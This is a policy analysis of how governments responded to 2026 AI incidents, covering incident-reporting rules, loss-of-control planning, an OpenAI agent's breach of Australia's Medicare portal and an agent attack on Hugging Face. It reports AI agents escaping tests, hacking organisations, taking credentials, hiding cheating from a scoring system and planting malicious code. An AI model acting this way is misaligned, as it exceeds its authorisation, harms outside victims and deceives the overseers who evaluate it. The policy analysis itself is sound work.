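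In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, was negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Two weeks later the talks had stopped, and Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Meanwhile, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan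 moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Safety and consumer groups wanted more than the senators were close to agreeing on. In a September letter published by the campaign group ARI (2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The July attack helped put all these proposals on the agenda at the same time, but it did not settle lawmakers' argument, already more than a year old, over whether Congress should override the states.

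### A reporting regime built on safety claims

Every reporting law has to define an incident. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* compares the problem to one faced by a company's cybersecurity team, which misses attacks if its definition is too narrow and wastes time if it is too wide. A complicated definition also causes delay while staff work out whether it applies.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes an alternative to fixed lists of incidents. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The company might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone without security training find and exploit software flaws, and cite test results as evidence. Any later event that weakened one of these claims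 would count as an incident, whether or not it caused harm.

The company would then have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. In the last phase, the agency would investigate with extensive access to the model and relevant documents. It could require every relevant developer, not only the one that had the incident, to improve its security. Ortega takes each part from an industry where failures can kill thousands, citing the NRC's rules for reactors, the NIH's rules for genetic engineering, and the way American aviation regulators write new rules after crash investigations.

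This definition adapts to each model and covers near misses, which the California law mostly leaves out. Its weakness is that the company writes the claims, so a developer that promises little, or makes only vague promises, will have fewer incidents to report. The agency would therefore need the power to reject a poor case before release, which would bring the scheme close to licensing. Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released models, though he notes that companies could write similar cases for models they use internally.

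### Planning for loss of control

Reporting rules depend on the recipients knowing how to respond. A year before the Hugging Face attack, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, found that governments and companies had no shared framework for detecting a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection might not contain a capable system, especially if it had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. The report recommends shared definitions, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and containment measures that developers prepare in advance, and suggests that governments consider compulsory reporting.

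RAND has also used an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which players act as senior US officials during AI-driven cyberattacks of uncertain origin. A central difficulty was working out who or what was behind the attacks. Officials can threaten or bargain with a hostile state, but neither works against an AI system acting on its own. Hugging Face faced a similar question about who or what was responsible for several days in July.

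The Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, ran two exercises and concluded that policymakers knew little about what a loss of control would involve. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts first list the signs that would precede the danger, then watch for documented examples. The seven signs are:

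- scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators
- deception
- resistance to shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but causes harm in new situations
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

A scale then runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in ordinary use, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally broken down and corrections no longer work.

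The July attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents took login details and other resources, hid their cheating from the scoring system and harmed another company, which fits much of level 4. The scale treats testing as safer than ordinary use, which is true only as long as the test environment contains the agents.

### The July dates under each reporting rule

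The most natural date for OpenAI's discovery of the attack is 20 July, when it matched the stolen login details. The table counts from that date, except for the cyber reporting law CIRCIA, under which the victim reports.

| Rule | Report due | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, 72 hours | 19 July at the latest, from Hugging Face | No, CISA had not finished the rule |
| California, 24 hours | 21 July | No, nobody was in imminent physical danger |
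| Ortega's proposal, 24 hours | 21 July | No, and it covers only released models |
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | No, not yet in force |
| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Doubtful |
| California, 15 days | 4 August | Arguable |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 15 days | 4 August | No, and it excludes structured testing |
| October practices | No binding date | No, published three months later |

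It is doubtful whether the EU duty applies, because it concerns models on the European market and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

It is less clear whether California's law applies. Nobody died or was injured, so only the clause on deceiving the developer could apply. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the law's exception for tests might not protect the company. But the outside researchers found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and the state would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. California's November lawsuit relied mainly on older laws.

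The AI Kill Switch Act might also not have covered the attack that made it famous because, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and a lawyer could argue that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that covers any test that affects outside systems.

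OpenAI published its admission on 21 July, earlier than most of these rules would have required a report, so quicker notice of the attack itself would have changed little. The more useful starting date is 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test. Counting from that alert, a 24-hour rule would have required a report by 28 June and a 72-hour rule by 30 June, more than a week before the agents got out on 8 July. A 15-day rule would have required one by 12 July, during the break-in.

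An early report might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's staff looked into the June alert and advised that stopping the test was unnecessary, and officials might have agreed. If the Cantwell and Rounds letter's count of tens of thousands of incidents is roughly right, a duty to report every near miss would also send the receiving agency more reports than it could handle. Officials would need a way to rank reports by severity, and NIST, CISA and the NSA list this among their areas for future work.

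## Britain, Australia, the European Union and China

The models behind the incidents of 2026 came from American companies. Other governments could not take a model offline worldwide with one letter, as the US Commerce Department did in June, and few had seen the strongest models. Some were still victims of the incidents, including Australia's. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the government did not find out until September.

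### The joint warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes published a joint statement on frontier AI. The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The two American signatories came from the NSA and CISA. The other four run national cyber security centres within their countries' electronic spying agencies.

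In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the Five Eyes cyber security agencies predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), is slightly misleading, because the agencies wrote that adversaries were already using AI. They expected a jump in ability within months. They argued that organisations could contain breaches quickly if they prepared, and did not predict that attacks would overwhelm defences.

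In the statement, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies asked company boards and executives to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that none of this advice was new. They also urged organisations to use AI to defend themselves. They asked software makers to build in security from the start, but proposed no limits on AI developers.

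When two American agencies advised allies to defend themselves with AI, another part of the US government was keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from those allies. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, sent ten days earlier, had made no exception for citizens of allied countries.

Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government bodies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, complained that Anthropic hadn't given Mythos to any banks in Europe or Australia, so they had no help in fixing their systems. Basic precautions stop many attacks, but they don't help a bank find an unknown flaw in its own software before someone else does.

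### Britain's tests and the Manchester Compact

Britain can check some of these forecasts itself, because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

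The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April. The agencies' talk of months rather than years looks justified for this kind of attack.

In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill. In a speech on 30 November he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies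 in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

There is a reasonable case for this order. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would be hard to enforce against a test on OpenAI's computers in the United States. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which any serious agreement on frontier AI needs. Countries may also find disclosure of incidents the easiest part to agree on, as they did with notification of nuclear accidents after Chernobyl.

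The case against working through the G20 is that it operates by consensus and has no permanent staff, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency already had one at the time of Chernobyl. Burnham has only a list of topics, which could easily end as another declaration like Bletchley's. Britain could also pass its own law while working through the G20. California passed a reporting law without waiting for Congress or a treaty, and a British bill that required companies to report incidents would give Burnham a working example to show the other members.

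### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It hacked into the site and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article drew on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

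The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

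The direct damage was small, but it took a long time for anyone in authority to hear about it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
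| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government sets the terms of a review | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. It then waited about four weeks to tell Australia, and published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack in the meantime. Its email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and was not read for a day and a half.

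A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. It could have removed most of the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the first 54 days, unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents well enough to notice a break-in. The Australian government was to blame for the last nine days. Information Age found that officials also worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

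A much smaller case that summer got a faster response. On 10 August, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about it the next day. Outsiders could see what had happened at the gym, but for almost three months only OpenAI could have reported the Medicare breach.

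### What Australia's ministers did

Australia's government had dropped a plan for mandatory AI guardrails and chosen to update existing laws instead, according to Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young, in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*. It had also set up an AI Safety Institute, which had begun testing models by mid-2026. When he announced the testing, Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, said that the time to deal with deceptive AI was while it was "still confined to the testing lab". Charlton could not have known that the agent broke into the Medicare portal at around the same time.

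In July, before OpenAI had disclosed the breach, the Australian government announced national AI Standards. Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment* says they should become law early in 2027 and that a new Office for AI is coordinating their design. It also claims that no other government has legislated such a framework, which seems inconsistent with the EU's AI Act unless the claim refers only to rules for investors. The timing helped because, as in Kingdon's other examples, ministers were already preparing a bill to which they could attach a response.

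Prime Minister Anthony Albanese rebuked OpenAI and said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The *Terms of Reference* published by the prime minister's department (PM&C) were more general, directing the review to assess whether existing offences, penalties and reporting duties were adequate. The AI Safety Institute, the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber coordinator and Services Australia took part in the review. In October, OpenAI told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

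PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, though it called the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government. Officials had good procedures for malicious hacking, but these were not designed for an incident like this one, so nobody considered its wider importance early on. The review concluded that more such incidents were likely.

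On 10 November Australian ministers announced that they would create an AI safety regulator and make companies report breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The regulator could impose large penalties on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

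The government also said it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and begun to carry them out. Several of them only ask it to "consider" or "explore" a measure, so accepting them does not commit it to adopting the measure. One of these measures is a new offence of failure to prevent harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit a crime if its model did something harmful and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, which is the main obstacle under ordinary hacking laws. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

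Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. By early December Australia had a review and a detailed plan, but companies still had no new duty to report anything. The plan was more specific than anything the White House had published, and it came less than two months after the breach became public.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

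The European Union already had a law in force, the AI Act, which gives the European Commission's AI Office power over any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted its models' role in the Hugging Face attack.

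A harder problem is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This probably excludes the Medicare agent and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The AI Office would have a stronger basis for asking about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, since OpenAI later sold that model. It could, for example, ask what stops the released model from behaving in the same way.

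It is unclear whether the AI Office used any of these powers in response to the 2026 incidents. It does not have to announce a request for information, so it could have questioned OpenAI without the public finding out. Private questioning may get franker answers from a company, but it does little to reassure people elsewhere in Europe who run systems that an agent might attack.

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Germany's new AI Security Institute does not change that. A national institute can still supply technical knowledge that regulators lack. The British government has learned a lot through its own institute, though the institute depends on companies' cooperation for early access to models.

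### Emergency planning in China

China put AI into its emergency planning well before these incidents. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency plan that mentions AI security alongside network and data security. That April, President Xi Jinping told the party's Politburo that China should build systems to monitor AI, give early warning of its risks and respond to emergencies. But the emergency plan covers every kind of disaster, deals with AI only briefly and does not set a threshold at which a misbehaving model becomes an emergency.

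China's rules on cyber incidents are much more precise. Measures from its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. They require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. The American law CIRCIA would allow 72 hours. An incident counts as serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

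The Chinese reporting deadlines would help less with an escaped agent than they might appear to. As under CIRCIA, the duty to report falls mainly on the victim, which may not know whose agent it was. A breach like the one in Australia, which took no personal data and caused little financial loss, might also fall below the thresholds for both.

Under rules from 2023, companies in China must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. Like the European rules, they therefore leave a gap in oversight of models that a developer is still testing or using internally.

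### What leverage each government has

**Britain** can bring others together, and its institute has access to some models before the public does and the staff to test them properly. Companies grant this access voluntarily, so Britain has to stay useful to them. Its G20 presidency lasts only a year, which leaves little time to turn the Manchester Compact into a text.

Intelligence ties give **Australia** early warnings about hostile states, but they did not help with the Medicare breach, because no allied agency seems to have known about it. Land and electricity may give Australia better leverage over AI companies. Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young reported that Anthropic was seeking data centre capacity there and wanted to make the country its second home for training models. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that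 data centre approvals came under closer scrutiny after the breach. The review recommended encouraging AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage". This could backfire, because a government may hesitate to penalise an investor it has worked hard to attract.

The **European Union** has the strongest legal position of the four because its market is large and its fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue. But withdrawing a model from Europe would not stop the developer from testing it in California, and a company that dislikes the rules can delay releasing its models in Europe.

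OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland **China**, so the Chinese government cannot threaten to bar them from its market. Its influence comes from its authority over the companies that make the best open models. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so Beijing's decisions before release matter to everyone else. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to bring governments together. Britain and China could therefore end up promoting rival forums, although both belong to the G20.

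## What the responses have in common and where they differ

US officials issued a binding order on the day the SolarWinds hack became public. They took almost two years to issue rules on recombinant DNA, and they have issued no federal order over the attack on Hugging Face. This difference depends more on whether an official already had suitable powers and how many organisations had to obey than on the amount of harm, which explains little of it.

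### The cases side by side

The table shows the number of days from when each event became public to the first measure that carried a penalty or a loss of federal money for noncompliance.

| Case | Type of shock | Days | Who led | Legal basis | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists' warning | About 700 | Researchers, then the NIH | Existing control of grants | Restrained research |
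| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Accident, little harm | 40 | NRC | Existing powers | Made plants safer, slowed new ones |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Accident, severe harm | 182 | IAEA | New treaty | Improved warning and emergency help |
| COVID-19, 2019 | Pandemic, cause disputed | Under 60 | China | New law | Restrained one suspected source |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Spying | 0 | CISA | Existing powers | Hardened defences |
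| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Crime | 21 | TSA | Existing powers | Hardened defences |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | New capability | 120 | Italy's privacy regulator | Existing powers | Restrained it for four weeks |
| Mythos and Fable, 2026 | New capability, reported safeguard failure | 3 | Commerce Department | Existing powers | Restrained them for up to 18 days |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Break-in by AI agents | 71, for a subpoena | California | Existing powers | No order on OpenAI's conduct after 137 days |
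| Medicare portal, 2026 | Break-in by an AI agent | None after more than 70 | Australian ministers | New law planned | None yet |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. The figure for Three Mile Island runs to May 1979, when the NRC ordered the owners of similar reactors to keep them shut until they had made changes. The figure for COVID-19 runs to China's ban on selling wild animals for food. It leaves out lockdowns because they were a response to the pandemic already under way. The count for Mythos and Fable starts with the release of Fable 5, and would be about two months if it started with the announcement of Mythos Preview. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT over its handling of personal data, an issue largely separate from the dangers that worry security agencies.

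All three measures that came within a month used existing powers, two of which did not closely match the problem. Commerce applied export rules to an online service, and the TSA regulated computer security under a law passed after the September 2001 attacks. The Dutch government had similarly demanded an export licence for a scientific paper on bird flu in 2012. The three fast measures also applied to few organisations, and Commerce's applied to only one. Existing powers did not always lead to a fast response. The NIH already controlled its grants in 1974 but still needed almost two years to write the rules.

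Restrictions on a technology were often short-lived. Italy let ChatGPT back after four weeks, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, and the 2014 pause in funding for some gain-of-function research lasted about three years. By contrast, many of the safety rules that followed Three Mile Island are still in force. One likely reason is that a company whose product is banned has a strong motive to lobby until the ban is lifted, whereas companies get used to the cost of better training or security. However, the recombinant DNA guidelines outlasted most of the fears behind them, and President Trump quickly removed some of the security requirements introduced after SolarWinds.

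None of the first binding measures in the table sped up a technology, partly because governments usually do that with money and contracts, which need no order and so aren't counted. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States tripled the budget of its National Science Foundation within two years. Officials can also want a capability that frightens them. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos for its own cyberattacks at about the time Commerce cut off other users.

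### The incidents that got no response

Famous cases are a biased sample, because many became famous through the government's response. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used its coding agent to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes Washington's main response as a sleepy congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. On 1 July 2026 the security firm Sysdig reported on JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware attacker to run from start to finish on AI, but even most AI policy specialists missed it.

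Other incidents came to light only because of Hugging Face. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, starting in April. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, one of them made an unauthorised attempt to get at money and also placed malicious code in a software repository. Meta disclosed its own hacking case on 6 August.

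Leaving out incidents that drew little response makes governments look more responsive than they are. It also makes it hard to tell which features of the famous cases led governments to act. The GTG-1002 campaign had a clear cause and involved a foreign state. People often use these two features to explain strong responses, but the campaign drew almost no response.

The incidents at Davis-Besse in 1977 and Three Mile Island in 1979 began similarly, but only the one at Three Mile Island melted the reactor core and led to a presidential commission. Visible danger may therefore affect whether a government responds at all, even though it is a poor predictor of how fast.

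Two other biases work in the opposite direction, leading observers to underestimate government responses. Officials can respond in private. The public knows about the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 partly because OpenAI talked about it. The 2026 incidents are also recent. Governments had not yet adopted the conventions 137 days after Chernobyl, so anyone judging the response then would have missed its main result.

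### What political scientists mean by a focusing event

Kingdon, who described the policy window, used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. By his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. It does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated in one place or group.

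Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, mostly by studying news coverage and testimony to Congress. He found that an event did more to change the debate when an organised group was ready to explain it and propose a remedy. Earthquakes had a group of scientists and engineers who wanted better preparation. Hurricanes had no such group at the time, and the hearings after them dealt largely with relief. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes much the same point from personal experience. It describes years of thinking about AI before ChatGPT appeared, with most of the action happening "beforehand in my head".

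The dispute holding up the FRONTIER Act in Congress resembles an earlier one over oil spills, which Birkland studied. For about 14 years, Congress failed to pass a general law on liability for oil spills, partly because the House and Senate disagreed over whether it should override state laws. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and seventeen months later the Oil Pollution Act became law, leaving the states free to be stricter. A large enough shock can evidently end such a dispute. But the tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil and television viewers saw the dead birds and otters, while the Hugging Face attack produced nothing to film.

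AI incidents also fit badly with the last part of Birkland's definition, that policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Everyone could see the oil spill, but an AI developer often learns of an incident first and chooses how much to disclose. OpenAI's disclosures came out between July and late September. This brought the story back into the news several times, but it also meant that Congress did not have all the facts when attention was greatest.

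### Five conditions for an international agreement

The newsletter comparison of past disasters that credited the IAEA with the quick adoption of the Chernobyl conventions also covered COVID-19 and the ozone hole, which led to a treaty two years after its discovery. The comparison proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely.

| Condition | Mythos | Hugging Face attack |
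|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | National testing bodies, no treaty body | The same |
| Clear cause | Yes, though experts disputed how exceptional the model was | Yes, once OpenAI admitted it |
| Harm across borders | No, only the possibility | Very little |
| Aligned politics | No | No |
| Available solutions | National ones only | National ones only |

**Institutions.** Britain's AI Security Institute could test the models, and the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies could agree on a warning. The IAEA brought the two sides in the Cold War together to draft a treaty, but neither the institute nor the agency heads can do that for the United States and China.

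The cases differed in how clear the cause was at first. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before the public learned whose agents had attacked it. The cause was obvious with Mythos because Anthropic had built the model and announced what it could do.

Mythos had harmed nobody abroad, and foreign customers suffered more from the June letter than from the model. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents and their main target both belonged to American companies. The Medicare breach meets the condition of harm across borders much better, and Australia did respond with a more detailed plan than Washington's.

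Americans disagree about how to handle the competition with China over AI. In a May 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

Congress had bills to consider and California already had a law, but no government had proposed treaty text. Burnham did not list topics for a Manchester Compact until the end of November.

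This test implies that neither event would produce an international agreement, and neither had by early December. This is weak confirmation, because crises rarely produce treaties. The conditions also come from the few cases they are supposed to explain.

### Eight criteria for an effective warning shot

Supporters of halting the development of more capable AI published a different test in 2026, with eight criteria for whether an event would lead to real limits on AI development, in one country or many. They applied the test to imagined events, such as a pandemic that AI helped to cause, and concluded that there may never be a warning shot that works.

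| Criterion | What it requires | Mythos | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event can plausibly happen | Met | Met |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent something worse | Probably met | Probably met |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weak | Partly met |
| Sudden | It happens within a short period | Partly met | Met |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need convincing | Partly met | Partly met |
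| Attributable | People see AI as the cause | Met | Met |
| Backlash | It turns people against further development | Weak | Partly met |
| Response available | A policy and its advocates are ready | Met | Partly met |

Both events met the first criterion because they happened. Whether they were timely depends on how soon one expects AI that nobody can control. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI risk often assumed there would be no useful warning before a catastrophe, and finds that assumption weaker now. The July attack supports that finding because OpenAI could still turn the agents off.

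The Hugging Face attack in July made a vivid story, but 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that it caused no major harm to the company's systems or customers, though it forced the security team into an emergency response. Mythos was more abstract, because its most alarming reported feats took place in tests of secret government networks. It also arrived after years of steady improvement in AI hacking, whereas the Hugging Face attack had a definite beginning and end.

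How surprising an incident is depends on the audience. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs a security policy centre at Georgetown University, called the July attack "just a matter of time". Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that researchers had been warning of such incidents for years. The fifteen state attorneys general nevertheless called the attack unprecedented. Their reaction matters more for this criterion than the researchers' does, because Toner was already convinced of the risk.

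AI's role in the July attack was about as clear as it could be, because OpenAI confirmed it. Establishing that role depended on OpenAI's cooperation and on good records. If the agents had come from an open model on a private computer, investigators might still be arguing about the cause.

Backlash is harder to judge. Mythos made some people want more access, including the cybersecurity specialists who asked for the return of Anthropic's models. After the Hugging Face attack, senators opened inquiries and one announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Yet in late July, when reporters asked Altman whether the attack had come up in his meetings with lawmakers, he said "not really", according to a reporter's notes in *AI #179 Part 2*. Most of the anger came in September, after further disclosures and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher.

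Finally, Commerce had an export power it could use against Anthropic within days, while officials had no obvious power over OpenAI's internal tests, only proposed bills. Those bills are poor evidence of the attack's influence. *The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act but cautioned that it might be too soon to credit them to the attack. The early date on the Kill Switch Act's draft supports that caution.

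The Hugging Face attack does better than Mythos on most of the criteria that concern the public, but Mythos led to a much tougher federal response. That response did not need a public outcry, because a few officials already had a relevant power and a reason to use it. The eight criteria therefore seem more useful for predicting hearings, lawsuits and bills than for predicting an executive order. The criteria also define success as limits on development. By that standard the October advice on containing agents barely counts, although someone who mainly wants safer testing might consider it a decent start.

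### Whether incidents change public opinion

Americans wanted more regulation before either model went offline and before the Hugging Face attack became known. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found majorities across the political spectrum saying the government had done too little about AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, the two days before the Commerce Department's letter. Voters chose between several pairs of policies and preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative. Later that month, during Anthropic's dispute with the government, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) also found overwhelming support for regulation in both parties.

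By autumn, about 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling it, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the president's main argument against slowing down.

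None of these polls measures how the July attack affected opinion. Different pollsters asked different questions, and by the autumn people had also heard about job losses, data centres and the researcher's resignation. Annenberg asked some of the same questions twice, but its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives 19 July as the last day of the second survey, two days before OpenAI admitted its role.

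An experiment could separate these influences by telling a randomly chosen half of the respondents about an incident and then asking everyone the same questions about regulation. Nobody seems to have published one on the 2026 attacks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a seven-country experiment, but the experiment varied the features of proposed regulations, not the news people had heard. In its survey data, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while political ideology made no clear difference. If incidents make AI seem riskier, they could raise support in both parties, but this is a guess from a correlation, and worried people may differ from others in many ways.

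Message research by the firm Engagious, which measures listeners' reactions to a script as they hear it, came closest to testing how citing an AI incident affects opinion. In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The firm then rewrote the script to use the Hugging Face attack. Because the script changed between rounds, the firm could not isolate the effect of the attack. More usefully, the first round found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

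Warnings alone may do little to engage the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent warnings, including a widely reported 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, had increased public interest in AI regulation. But polls suggest that most voters already support regulation, so persuading more of them may not help much, because voters can favour a policy for years without punishing anyone who ignores it.

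### Soares's case against relying on warning shots

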